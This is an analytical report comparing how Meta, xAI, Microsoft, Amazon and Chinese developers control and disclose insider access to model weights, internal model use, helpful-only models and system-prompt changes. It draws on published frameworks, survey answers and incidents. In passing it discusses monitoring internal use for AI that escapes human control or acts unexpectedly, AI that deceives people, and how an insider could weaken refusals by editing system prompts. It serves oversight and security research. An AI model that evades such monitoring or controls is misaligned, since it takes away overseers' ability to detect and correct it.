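Safety testing creates another internal risk because it can leave a company with versions of a model that are more dangerous than any it will sell. To find out how dangerous a model could be, Microsoft's testers may fine-tune it to get better at the dangerous task or connect it to tools that help. Amazon likewise runs "maximal capability evaluations" to find the most its models can do. This is good practice, since testing only a model that refuses dangerous requests would miss much of what it can do.

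Microsoft told the OECD that its AI Red Team, which attacks its models to find weaknesses, keeps test results in an environment where every operation needs an access request. This protects the results, but neither company says who may use the modified models or whether it deletes them after the tests.

### What a self-written policy can prove

A company's own policy is good evidence of what it has promised, and outsiders can compare versions from different years, as with Microsoft's two, to see how the promises have changed. Unflattering statements are often the most believable. Microsoft admits that security for critical-risk models needs more work, and Amazon mentions that staff keep local copies, though both companies had little to gain by saying so.

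Amazon says it audits permission groups to make sure that "the smallest number of personnel" can carry out privileged operations. This favorable claim is hard to judge because Amazon doesn't say how many people have that access or who carries out the audits.

Outsiders check parts of both companies' work. Microsoft holds standard security certificates such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2, for which third parties assess its products. Those assessments may well find bad access management in general, but they aren't designed to establish how many people can copy a particular AI model. Amazon got feedback from METR while writing its framework, and later had METR evaluate how far its Nova Premier model could automate AI research. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* concluded that the model was safe for public release. That conclusion is about what the model can do in customers' hands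 and doesn't show which employees could take it.

Scoring the policies more carefully wouldn't solve this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn partly from practice in nuclear power, aviation and finance, and supported each score with quotations. This is a good way to find out what companies have committed to, but a company could score well while ignoring its own policy, or score badly because its framework leaves out good controls that it uses. Microsoft's encryption may be a small example of such an omission.

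A company can also describe sound controls and still suffer a serious failure. In October 2023 Microsoft told the British government that it had "strong identity and access control", though a few months earlier hackers had used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read American officials' email.

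## How Meta and xAI changed their wording between 2025 and 2026

Meta and xAI rewrote their safety frameworks between February 2025 and June 2026. Meta replaced two rules on who could access its most dangerous models with a general promise of stronger controls. xAI at first did little more than assert that its security was good enough, but it has since named the attackers it plans for, a government security standard and a type of audit.

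The current texts are Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, from April 2026, and the framework of xAI (2026), which took effect on 30 June. Meta adds some detail in the safety reports it publishes with new models. Together, these documents go this far on the eight questions:

| Question | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read the weights? | Access "is limited"; no roles or number | People whose role allows it; no number |
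| Second approver? | Nothing | Nothing |
| Logs of access to weights? | Continuous monitoring for unauthorised access | Real-time monitoring to prevent unauthorised transfer |
| Logs of internal use? | Some monitoring, as evidence for reports to authorities | Nothing |
| Helpful-only models? | Meta makes them; nothing on who may use them | Nothing |
| Cloud staff? | Nothing | Nothing |
| Exceptions? | Nothing | Nothing |
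| Outside checks? | Outside tests of models, but nothing on security | SOC 2 audits, with no stated scope |

### The access limits Meta removed

In version 1.1 of its framework, Meta (2025) rated models as moderate, high or critical risk and limited access to models with the top two ratings. Only "a core research team" could have access to a high-risk model, and only "a small number of experts" to a critical-risk one. Meta gave no numbers, so a core research team could be 15 people or 300. Still, Meta would have had trouble arguing that it had kept to its policy if half the company could download a high-risk model.

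Version 2 has no such limits:

| | Version 1.1 (February 2025) | Version 2 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a high-risk model | A core research team | "Heightened access controls" on the weights |
| Release of a high-risk model | Not until Meta reduces the risk to moderate | Allowed once safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| Access to a critical-risk model | A small number of experts | Heightened access controls, which one or two named executives oversee |
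| Development of a critical-risk model | Stops if Meta cannot reduce the risk | Continues only if the risk is within acceptable levels |
| What security should prevent | Hacking and exfiltration (copying the weights out) | Tampering and exfiltration |

Meta doesn't publish its normal level of control, so readers can't tell how much stricter "heightened" is. A company where 5,000 engineers could ordinarily read the weights could cut that number to 4,000 and still keep this promise.

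Version 1.1 also limited "access" without specifying to what, so the rule could have covered running a model as well as copying it. The new promise covers only the weights, so it wouldn't stop an employee outside the core team from using a high-risk model through an internal chat tool, which the old rule might have prohibited.

Adding tampering is an improvement. In both versions, though, Meta promises security for critical models only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". In version 1.1 that qualifier seemed to apply to the defences against hacking but not to the rule limiting access to a small number of experts. In version 2 it applies to the access controls too, so Meta could cite cost as a reason for weaker ones. Neither version has this qualifier at the high level. Perhaps Meta expects critical models to attract attackers, such as states, that it can't promise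 to stop.

Meta says its change log will record the justification for each update. The log for version 2 lists the new thresholds, the new risk areas and the executives now in charge, but not the removal of the two access limits. The closest entry is a remark that Meta will start security processes "commensurate with the threshold". Readers can find the removal only by comparing the two versions' tables of thresholds.

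### Why strict limits get in the way of development

Version 2 does give a reason for avoiding strict limits on access to the weights, but only for critical models. A model can be critical because continuing to develop it could contribute to a catastrophe, or because releasing it would make possible an attack that Meta cannot prevent. Meta says the security needed for such a model would include a strict cut in access to the weights, which would be "functionally incompatible with continued active development" because development needs a broader team to interact with the model.

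Meta then says that it will continue developing such a model only once safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower. So the remark, which out of context sounds like a refusal to limit access, is closer to an admission that Meta can't keep working normally on a model dangerous enough to lock away. Version 1.1 similarly paired access for a few experts with a halt in development. The remark doesn't explain why Meta dropped the core research team rule for high-risk models, where it claims no such incompatibility.

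Restricting insider access can make models harder to develop and test. A large training run needs people to keep thousands of chips working, fix the code when the run fails, and test each checkpoint. If an engineer has to wait a day for permission to inspect a faulty checkpoint, expensive hardware may sit idle. Tight limits can also shut out safety testers, the people most likely to notice that a model is dangerous.

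However, most of these people don't need to copy the weights. RAND's caps for SL3, for example, let far more people run code on the weights than copy them. In its remark, Meta treats interacting with a model and having access to its weights as the same thing. A company can separate them with the right tools, although building those tools costs money and slows some research. RAND's experts disagreed about whether very small access lists are workable, so Meta's view is defensible. It would be more persuasive if Meta said which tasks need direct access and how many people do them.

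### What version 2 adds about insiders

Meta now promises baseline controls against theft or tampering by "internal and external threat actors". The wording closely resembles that of California's law, which took effect about three months before Meta updated its framework. The promise covers models that Meta releases under the framework. It is less clear whether it also covers models that Meta keeps for its own staff, although elsewhere Meta counts internal use as a kind of deployment.

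Meta also added internal-use risk reports. It says it will regularly assess whether its own use of frontier models could cause a catastrophe, and will give "relevant authorities" a summary "as appropriate", but the public does not learn what the reports contain. This commitment also matches a duty in California.

The reports will draw on monitoring, so Meta presumably watches at least some internal use. Meta also says it will need systems to analyse how its staff use internal models in order to assess certain future risks, which suggests some of this monitoring doesn't exist yet. It is mainly looking for AI that escapes human control. It expects chemical, biological and cyber harm to come more often from outsiders misusing released models, but considers loss of control about equally likely in any kind of deployment, including internal use. None of the framework's threat scenarios covers an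 executive who quietly uses an unrestricted model for political advantage.

Version 2 is clearer about who is responsible. Version 1.1 left release decisions to "a leadership team". In Version 2, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign each model's rating, and either can approve the model for deployment, though another passage requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. One or both also oversee access to the weights of critical models. The director works under the Chief AI Officer, so this isn't a two-person rule in the usual sense, where the second person is free to refuse.

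Meta was still developing its protocol for whistleblower reports in April 2026, but it said that every report would ultimately go to the internal governance team and the same two people, the Chief AI Officer and the director. Employees will be able to report anonymously, and Meta promises not to retaliate against those who report in good faith. But if an employee reported the Chief AI Officer for misusing a model, the Chief AI Officer would be among those who received the report. California's law allows an exception for such cases, but Meta's framework doesn't include one. The procedure would therefore work worst against abuse by people at the top of the company, which is the kind that most worries Davidson and colleagues.

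### Muse Spark, the first high-risk model under the new rules

Meta had to apply the new access clause almost immediately. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), a Meta post from 8 April, presented version 2 with its safety work on a new model, Muse Spark. Meta had released the weights of its Llama models, but Muse Spark is closed, as *Life After Llama* describes, so Meta now had weights to protect.

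Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, rates the model high-risk for chemical and biological misuse before safeguards. Meta found that the model scored well above human experts on some tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. It scored 88.4% on the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, while experts scored about 60% on a subset of the questions. Meta couldn't rule out that releasing the model without safeguards would substantially help someone carry out an attack.

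Version 1.1's rule restricting high-risk models to a core research team might not have applied to Muse Spark, because the two versions define "high" differently. In version 1.1, a high-risk model gave "significant uplift" towards an attack without making the attack possible by itself. In version 2, a model is high-risk if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to an attack, which Meta defines as being a material factor in the outcome. That threshold is probably easier to reach, especially as Meta gave Muse Spark the rating because it couldn't rule the danger out. Under the old definition, the model might have been rated moderate, with no fixed limit on access. The timing is consistent with Meta removing the rule just before it would have applied, but doesn't establish it.

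Version 2 is also more definite about how long the controls last. Version 1.1 left open whether the core research team rule would lapse once safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate. In version 2, Meta bases security measures on a model's risk rating before safeguards and says it requires mitigations throughout the model's life. Version 2 therefore probably applies to more models, and for longer, but its commitments for each model are vaguer.

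### What Meta disclosed about Muse Spark's security

Because Muse Spark was high-risk before safeguards, the framework required heightened access controls. Meta had also promised that its reports would include an overview of its security against external or internal threats. The overview takes up about half a page of a report that runs to more than 150. In it, Meta lists five parts of its approach:

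- a central inventory of weights, which tracks their locations throughout a model's life and has a process for finding unregistered copies
- a sensitivity score for each checkpoint, with stricter controls for higher scores
- limits on access, with controls on reading and writing the weights
- continuous monitoring for unauthorised access, tampering or theft, and tools for investigating it
- staff who gather intelligence on likely attackers.

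The inventory is the most useful item because an employee might copy a checkpoint for an experiment and forget about it, and Meta at least says it looks for such copies. The EU code's measures include a similar register, so Meta seems to have adopted at least one measure from a code it refused to sign. Meta's wording in this passage, including "systemic risks" and "post-market monitoring", also comes from European regulation.

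Sensitivity scores make sense too, since an early checkpoint that can barely write a sentence needs less protection than a finished model. But Meta doesn't give Muse Spark's score or say which controls a high score requires, so readers can't tell what Meta "heightened" when it rated the model high-risk, or whether it changed anything.

The access item is a single sentence, with no headcount, list of roles or mention of a second approver. The overview never explicitly mentions insiders, although monitoring for unauthorised access would catch some of them. Monitoring would be less useful against a researcher who is authorised to read the weights and decides to take them. The overview also sets no rules for internal use.

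Meta tested a helpful-only version of Muse Spark and deserves some credit for disclosing this. But that version would be the most useful one to anyone planning a biological attack, and Meta doesn't say who can use it, whether the company logs their conversations, or whether it deletes the model after testing.

Meta is far more precise about its defences against customers. It reports that the deployed system refused 98.0% of the requests in BioTIER, a test made up of questions whose answers could help someone develop biological weapons. Its framework sets a minimum of 80%. Meta withholds some details of its safeguards and says publishing them would weaken the protection. It gives no such explanation for the gaps in the security overview.

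### Why Muse Spark's safety rating depends on access controls

Meta rated Muse Spark "moderate or lower" after adding safeguards, and released it. The safeguards include refusals and systems that track suspicious users over time. They work on people who use the model through Meta's products, but not on a thief who has the weights or an employee with the helpful-only version.

Meta says it didn't test what someone could do by maliciously fine-tuning Muse Spark, because it assumed "a user without access to model weights". That is reasonable for a closed model, but the moderate rating then holds only as long as nobody takes the weights. The whole assessment depends on this assumption, and the public evidence for it is the half-page on security.

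For chemical and biological weapons, Meta's framework defines critical risk partly as the ability to help an attacker before full deployment, including through theft of the weights or internal use. A stolen copy of Muse Spark would have no working safeguards, and Meta couldn't rule out that the model would be dangerous without them. Muse Spark might therefore belong at the critical level rather than the high one. Meta may have had good grounds for the lower rating, for example if it judged theft very unlikely. But then the rating would depend on how good Meta's security is, which outsiders can't assess from five general points.

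### The later Muse reports

Meta's later reports add nothing on access, although the models became more capable. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a version released in June that uses several agents to reason about hard problems. Meta again rated the risk of chemical and biological misuse as high before safeguards. The report's two-sentence security section refers readers to "the same pillars" as in the first report.

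A month later, in its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), Meta couldn't rule out high risk in cybersecurity either. The new model solved 92.9% of the hacking challenges in the Cybench test on the first attempt, up from 65.4% for the original Muse Spark. Meta also began selling API access to outside developers and added safeguards for it. It again wrote two sentences about security that refer back to April.

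Meta says that its controls become stricter as a checkpoint's sensitivity score rises. A model that might be dangerous in two areas would presumably score higher than a model that was dangerous in one, unless Muse Spark was already at the top of the scale. Meta didn't need to describe the controls again if they hadn't changed, but readers can't tell whether the stricter controls ever took effect.

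In October Meta released Muse Wonder, which it calls its most capable series of models so far (*Muse Wonder*, 2026). Meta again couldn't rule out high chemical and biological risk without safeguards, according to *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026). It published a model card at launch and said that a full report with more safety evaluations would follow "soon". In its framework, Meta promises a report "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", which leaves room for a delay, but customers could use the model before outsiders could read the full assessment.

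### xAI's security claims

xAI has always kept its account of security short. Its draft framework of February 2025 set the aim of stopping a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. By the version of August 2025, xAI was saying that its security was already sufficient for this. A disgruntled employee is also a non-state actor, so the claim arguably covered insiders, but xAI didn't explain what it had done to stop them.

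AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks AI companies' safety practices, called the August claim not credible. It also objected that xAI hadn't justified the claim and had said nothing about its plans for future security. Anyone could see that xAI had given no evidence, but no outsider, including AI Lab Watch, could test whether the company could have stopped a determined thief.

xAI issued another version in December 2025, shortly before California's law took effect, and the current one in June 2026. In the current text, xAI says that it will maintain a "Security Goal", a document identifying the attackers its security is designed to stop. They include sophisticated non-state actors, insiders and state-sponsored groups. xAI will review the document at least once a year. The term comes from the EU code, which obliges signatories such as xAI to include insiders, so xAI may have listed them because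 it had to. The list alone doesn't show that anyone at the company has worked out how an insider might steal a model.

In August 2025 xAI said its security was sufficient against one kind of attacker. It now says it designs its security against several kinds and calls its standards "appropriate", but it doesn't say they would stop any of them. This weaker claim is probably more honest. It is also safer for the company, because California punishes false statements about catastrophic risk.

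xAI says it protects its weights with encryption, role-based access, and real-time monitoring to prevent unauthorised transfer. This is only slightly more informative than the stock phrase "access is role-based and monitored". The monitoring is meant to prevent copying, so it wouldn't necessarily record who reads the weights in place or what staff ask an unreleased model. xAI doesn't mention limiting how many people have access or requiring a second person's approval, which RAND expects from SL3 onwards. Yet xAI lists state-sponsored attackers as a threat, and defending against them calls for a level above SL3.

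Much of the remaining text on protecting models concerns outsiders. xAI, for example, describes measures against distillation, in which someone trains a cheaper model on a large number of another model's answers. Customers can attempt this without insider access.

xAI does promise least privilege, but in a paragraph about protecting "personal data and user content". That promise should stop an employee from browsing customers' conversations without a work reason. It doesn't clearly limit who can copy Grok. A quick reader could easily miss the distinction, because the paragraph comes directly after the one on weights and uses similar language.

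### What the named standards require

The biggest change is that xAI now cites outside standards, including NIST 800-171. This is a set of requirements from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that the US government uses for contractors holding sensitive but unclassified government information. Its third revision, from 2024, requires least privilege, separation of duties, logging, screening of people before they get access, and training staff to recognise signs of an insider threat. If xAI applies all of this to the systems that hold its weights, its insider controls are considerably better than its own description suggests.

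But xAI says only that it adopted its standards "based on" 800-171. That could mean xAI meets every requirement, or that it used the document as a starting point and left out some of its requirements. xAI also doesn't say which of its systems the standards cover.

Even full compliance with NIST 800-171 would leave gaps. NIST wrote the standard mainly to keep information confidential, so it helps more against theft than against tampering. It has no general two-person rule. That requirement is in 800-172, a companion document for organisations facing more capable attackers, and xAI doesn't mention that document. The standard also doesn't limit how many people have access, so a company could decide that 400 engineers need the weights for their jobs and still comply with least privilege.

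SOC 2 is an audit report that American accountants developed for companies that handle other people's data. An independent auditor checks a company's controls against general criteria for security and, if the company chooses, for other areas such as confidentiality and privacy. A Type I report covers whether the controls are well designed on a given date. A Type II report, which xAI says it has, also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. A Type II report is better evidence than anything in Meta's framework because an outside auditor has checked that the controls work in practice.

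However, the company chooses which systems the auditor examines and which controls it uses to meet the criteria. Customers usually ask for a SOC 2 report to check that their data is safe, so an auditor could examine the service that handles their requests without looking at the computers where xAI trains Grok. Companies normally share these reports only with customers and others who agree to keep them confidential. xAI could clear up much of the uncertainty by stating whether its audit covers the storage of model weights.

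xAI's 2026 text partly addresses AI Lab Watch's criticisms. xAI now offers some justification, a standard and an audit, where the site had found none. For the future, it promises only the annual review of the Security Goal. Microsoft says, though tentatively, which controls it would add as its models become more dangerous, but xAI doesn't. The site's doubts about credibility also apply less now, because xAI no longer makes the specific claim that prompted them.

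### Who can change Grok's instructions

xAI's framework is weakest on tampering. xAI lists three safeguards against misuse: training Grok to refuse harmful requests, filters, and system prompts that instruct it to follow the company's basic refusal policy. Anyone who can edit the system prompt can therefore weaken one of the three. xAI doesn't say who has that power, whether a second person must approve an edit, or whether it keeps a record of changes.

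xAI's plans for responding to incidents have a similar gap. The company says it may cut off the user accounts involved in a serious incident or temporarily shut down the system. It invites employees to raise concerns and assigns each risk to an unnamed owner. But it has no specific procedure for an incident caused by one of its own engineers, and it doesn't say who could overrule a senior executive who wanted Grok to behave differently.

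## What Chinese developers have published

None of the leading Chinese developers appears to have published a safety framework, as Meta and xAI have. The nearest equivalent is a joint pledge, the AI Safety Commitments, which 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. One developer, Zhipu (now called Z.ai), has also answered a survey on how it controls internal use of its models. Its answers on that subject are more specific than anything in Microsoft's or Amazon's frameworks.

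### China's AI Safety Commitments

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry, announced the commitments. The AI Industry Alliance, an industry group guided by the ministry, led the effort. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) found that the text closely resembles the Seoul commitments and sometimes uses identical language. Singer thinks the ministry's backing gives the promises particular weight. Recommendations that the alliance drew up in 2019 and 2020 became the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

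The first signatories were Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, ByteDance (through its cloud business, Volcano Engine), China Mobile, China Telecom's AI company, DeepSeek, Fourth Paradigm, Huawei, iFlytek, Megvii, MiniMax, SenseTime, Tencent, Zhipu, 01.AI and the security company 360. Moonshot is not on this list, though it may have signed later.

Searching English documents for these companies by brand name can miss relevant ones. An English copy of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) gives DeepSeek's registered name as "DeepQuest" and MiniMax's as "Shanghai Xiyu", so searching it for either brand finds nothing.

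The commitments contain one sentence on access, in which signatories promise to "encrypt operational data and enforce access controls" so that only authorised users can reach business secrets, private information and the databases that customers upload. The text does not mention model weights, the companies' own staff or internal use of models.

The sentence seems to be mainly about the data a company handles in its business, which is what the Chinese term for operational data, 业务数据, normally means. The passage goes on to promise that models will not leak such material in their answers. The sentence could be read generously to cover the weights of an unreleased model, since these are presumably a business secret. But a company could probably keep the promise by restricting access to its customers' documents, even if every engineer could copy its best model.

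The signatories also promise to test their infrastructure for weaknesses, monitor it and assign responsibility for handling incidents. The monitoring covers the hardware and software on which they deploy AI systems, but an employee who wanted the weights might take them from the training machines instead.

Singer notes that the Chinese text has fuller requirements on data and infrastructure than the Seoul text and puts less emphasis on red lines. It also does not include a promise like the Seoul signatories' to guard against insider threats to unreleased weights. If the drafters worked from the Seoul text, as Singer believes, they may have left this out on purpose, perhaps because so many Chinese companies release their weights.

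Another commitment is to "proactively disclose safety and security governance measures". Controls on insiders are measures of this kind, but the text doesn't specify which measures a company must disclose, so a company could describe only its content filters.

### The 2025 revision and a possible set of disclosures

In July 2025 the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of research institutions that represents China in international discussions of AI safety, launched a revised version, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). It adds commitments to cooperate internationally and to prevent the misuse of AI in high-risk settings. The sentence on access is almost unchanged, and the framework still does not cover weights, staff or internal use.

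Sources disagree about whether DeepSeek signed the revision. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, described the company as conspicuously absent from the second round. A reader commented below the article that this was misleading because the second round was a plan for future work that companies had not yet signed. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), an assessment of nine AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, lists DeepSeek as a signatory. The disagreement matters little for insider access, which both versions cover in nearly the same way.

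More importantly, the reader also claimed that in July 2025 DeepSeek and other large companies disclosed on a CAICT website how they had carried out the original commitments. This is plausible because, when CAICT announced the revision, it referred to the results of leading companies' voluntary commitments and said it would put the new framework into practice through disclosure and testing.

If these disclosures exist, they are the most likely place to find a Chinese developer's own description of its access controls. Companies that followed the commitments' headings would have written mostly about data and infrastructure, though some may have covered more.

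### Who promised a framework, and who published one

MLex (2025) reported that Zhipu was the only Chinese company on the Seoul list until MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris deadline for frameworks. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the official page for the pledge, lists no additions after that date.

By October 2025, none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the pledge, according to Elmgren and colleagues. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 published policies, none from a Chinese developer. The list does include companies outside the United States, among them Naver of South Korea and G42 of Abu Dhabi.

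| Developer | China's commitments, 2024 | Seoul commitments | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Signed | Did not sign | The Future of Life Institute found none |
| Alibaba (Qwen models) | Signed | Did not sign | The Future of Life Institute found none |
| Moonshot (Kimi) | Not among the first signatories | Did not sign | None on METR's list |
| Z.ai (GLM) | Signed | Signed in 2024 | None, by the company's own account |
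| MiniMax | Signed | Signed in 2025 | None on METR's list |
| ByteDance (Doubao) | Signed through Volcano Engine | Did not sign | None on METR's list |
| Tencent (Hunyuan) | Signed | Did not sign | None on METR's list |

One source, the Future of Life Institute (2025), contradicts the entry for Z.ai. It recorded in late 2025 that the company had published a framework and was implementing it. This was probably an error, because Z.ai chose the answer "No official Safety Framework published (yet)" in the institute's 2026 survey. The 2025 entry closely matches another of the survey's multiple-choice answers, so someone at Z.ai may have picked that answer with an internal document in mind.

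*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026) lists three people from Z.ai among its contributors, along with five from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. Z.ai evidently has staff working on the subject, though their contribution doesn't by itself oblige the company to follow the framework.

### DeepSeek, Alibaba and the less examined companies

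The Future of Life Institute looked for public plans to monitor and control the internal use of models and found none from DeepSeek or Alibaba. Neither company answered its survey. The institute cites Chinese government pages and a Chinese copy of the commitments, so its finding is better evidence than a failed search of English sources alone would be. But the institute looked for safety plans, and a company could describe its access controls somewhere else.

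DeepSeek has published some things that other developers keep private. According to the institute, it has released checkpoints from the middle of training as well as finished models, so nobody needs an insider's help to get them. Outsiders still can't tell who at DeepSeek can access the checkpoints of its next model or change the chatbot that the company runs.

The institute reports that Alibaba divides its safety work between the team that builds the Qwen models and a company-wide security team. It describes this division as a safety strategy and doesn't report which team controls access to the weights. The division could be a useful check on insiders if the model builders had to ask the security team for access.

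The evidence on Moonshot, MiniMax, ByteDance and Tencent is weaker still. The institute's 2026 index doesn't cover them. Their absence from METR's list shows that METR knew of no safety framework from any of them, but METR wasn't looking for technical reports, security certificates or Chinese-language trust pages. It is therefore fair to say that these four companies have no known safety framework, but not that they have disclosed nothing.

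Z.ai and MiniMax have also sold shares to the public in Hong Kong, where a prospectus is published in English and Chinese and must warn investors about risks to the business. For an AI company, those risks could include departing researchers and leaked trade secrets, so a prospectus might describe confidentiality agreements or access limits that the company has never put in a safety document. But the wording is usually general, and lawyers write it to protect the company if something goes wrong. A prospectus would be better evidence that a company had considered theft than of how many people had enough access to commit it.

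Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance all run cloud businesses, whose customers commonly ask for security certificates, but these would have the same limits as Microsoft's.

### Z.ai's answers on internal use

Z.ai is the best documented of the seven developers because it answered the Future of Life Institute's survey in both 2025 and 2026. The survey has three questions on internal use and none on who can reach the weights, so it leaves most of the eight questions open:

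| Question | Z.ai's survey answers |
|---|---|
| Who can read the weights? | No question on this |
| Second approver? | No question on this |
| Logs of access to weights? | No question on this |
| Logs of internal use? | Logs all inputs and outputs, keeps them for at least 30 days, and analyses them for abnormal activity |
| Helpful-only models? | In 2025, temporary access for staff with a research need; in 2026, Z.ai did not select this option |
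| Cloud staff? | No question on this |
| Exceptions? | No question on this |
| Outside checks? | No question on security audits |

Z.ai says it logs every staff prompt and model reply once a model is in broad use inside the company. It analyses all these interactions for harmful use and for attempts by the AI to do something unexpected. It also monitors output live, and can automatically edit a suspicious answer or have the model produce a new one.

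This is close to what Davidson and colleagues ask for. xAI's framework doesn't mention such logs, but the company said in the Future of Life Institute's survey (2025) that it kept them for at least 30 days. It selected none of the other safeguards, and said it had no formal risk management requirements for internal use. Z.ai said it had formal requirements, but less strict ones than for models it releases.

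Z.ai chose these answers from a list that the institute wrote. An employee who ticks "logging all inputs and outputs" doesn't have to explain who reads the logs, whether senior managers can switch them off, or what happens when the analysis finds something. Nobody outside the company appears to have checked the answers. Z.ai also faces less legal risk for an inaccurate survey answer than a large developer in California would for a false statement in its framework.

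If Z.ai keeps the logs for only thirty days, they will be gone by the time an investigation begins three months after the misuse. Conversation logs also don't record someone copying the weights or using the copy on another machine.

In 2025 Z.ai said it restricted helpful-only models to staff who applied with a legitimate research need, and gave them access only for a limited time. This was one of the clearest statements on helpful-only models among the developers compared here. A year later Z.ai again selected the other four safeguards but not this one, which was still on the list. It may have dropped the rule, stopped keeping such models, or had a different person fill in the form.

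In other answers from 2026, Z.ai said it could return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, and that it had tested this in the past year, including on models in internal use. It reported a written emergency plan, a named incident commander and at least one live drill. If an engineer secretly altered a model that Z.ai runs, these arrangements could help end the damage sooner once somebody noticed. They don't control who can make such a change, and Z.ai cannot recall a version that users have already downloaded.

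The institute found no clear whistleblowing channel at Z.ai, so an employee who saw a colleague misuse a model might not know where to report it. The institute recommended that the company create and publicise one.

### What Chinese institutions recommend

Chinese research and standards bodies have written more about severe AI risks than the companies have. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI. Elmgren and colleagues describe it as a detailed process for monitoring and managing risks from the most capable models. The two organisations wrote it as a guide, so it isn't evidence of what DeepSeek or Alibaba does.

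The laboratory applied the framework to a range of Chinese and foreign models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). It analysed each risk by where people deploy a model, who or what poses the threat, and which of the model's abilities make the harm possible. A disloyal employee would count as a source of threat, but the seven risks it assessed, such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that deceives people, are about what models can do. These tests help to show how much damage a stolen model could cause, but not how easily an insider could steal it.

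The main national guidance is the AI Safety Governance Framework. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, wrote the first version, *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), which sets out general principles and safety guidelines. Version 2.0 followed in September 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute, it calls for strict control and full traceability of how models are used, so that nobody can use advanced AI to develop mass-casualty weapons. It also says that AI must always remain under human control.

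Full traceability would be a demanding standard for a developer to apply to its own staff, because the company would need logs, like the ones Z.ai describes, to know who had used a model and for what. But the passage concerns only one kind of misuse, and it covers the use of models rather than the custody of weights. The institute classes the framework as policy guidance, not binding law.

The institute also describes a voluntary Chinese standard on AI risk management. Assessors check whether a company's leaders have assigned responsibilities and set aside enough resources, how often the company monitors its main risks, and what tools it uses to do so. A company could use the standard to organise its defences against theft by staff if it considered that a main risk, but a company that didn't could apparently do well in the assessment without such defences.

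Shanghai also requires compliance reviews of high-risk AI products, and Shenzhen requires assessments of high-risk AI before its use. The institute says these local rules don't apply to Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba, which are based elsewhere. They may well apply to MiniMax in Shanghai and Tencent in Shenzhen, but the institute's summary of the rules doesn't mention access to weights.

### Why the companies may say so little

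Chinese developers may tell regulators things they don't tell the public. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists several Chinese rules that require companies to report incidents, often quickly. Since August 2023, for example, a company that finds illegal content or misuse on its generative AI service has had to stop it, fix the problem and inform the authorities. Z.ai says its policy would be to notify a regulator, without making a public statement, if safety tests showed that a model was unacceptably risky.

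This helps explain why the public hears little about incidents in China, but it doesn't explain as well why companies don't describe their controls. The rules the institute cites mostly concern harmful content and what users do with a service, so a company could comply fully with them without telling anyone how many of its engineers can copy a model.

Custom probably also plays a part. Chinese companies made their pledges together, through bodies close to a ministry, and may see those bodies as the right audience for details. All four American companies had promised in Seoul to publish their own frameworks, while most of the Chinese developers had not.

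Z.ai has explained why it is withholding a related document, its plan for keeping artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) under control. In 2025 it told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that its models had not reached that level, "so we prefer not to release the related plans". A year later it said instead that the field was changing fast and that much about the solutions remained uncertain. Neither reason would justify silence about who can copy the weights, since that is a question about present practice.

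The explanation most specific to these companies is that they release model weights openly. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and once anyone could download them, it had no reason to publish a list of the staff who could copy them. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, with hacking abilities similar to those of a leading American model from that February.

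Before June, however, only people inside Z.ai had the finished model. The company also still runs its own service, where an insider could alter the system prompt for every customer. And open release doesn't explain the silence about closed models. ByteDance keeps the weights of its main Doubao models private, and Alibaba has done the same with some of its largest Qwen models, so an employee at either company could steal them.

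## What incidents at xAI and Meta reveal about internal access

Companies describe their own controls in policies and survey answers, but incidents show what happened when somebody made a mistake, ignored a rule or perhaps stole something. Most of the well-documented incidents among the developers compared here involve xAI, and two important ones involve Meta.

An incident report can show that a control failed or was missing on one occasion, but not how often controls fail. If an employee leaks one key, outsiders can't call the company unusually careless without knowing how many keys it issues and how likely anyone was to notice the leak. Security companies constantly search public code for leaked keys, and users notice within hours when a popular chatbot behaves oddly. Outsiders have no similar way to spot an employee secretly copying a model's weights. So xAI's longer list of incidents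 doesn't prove that its controls are worse than Amazon's.

| Incident | Kind of access | How it came to light | What the company had published |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA leak, March 2023 | Weight access, by outside researchers | Someone posted the files online | Rules on who could apply for the weights |
| Grok prompt change, February 2025 | Tampering | Users found the instruction | A draft framework that aimed to prevent theft |
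| First leaked xAI key, March to April 2025 | Use of private models | A security company's scan | The same draft |
| Grok prompt change, May 2025 | Tampering | Users saw strange replies | The same draft |
| Second leaked xAI key, July 2025 | Use of private models | A security company's scan | The same draft |
| Alleged copying of xAI files, July 2025 | Theft of trade secrets | xAI's review of its own logs | The same draft |
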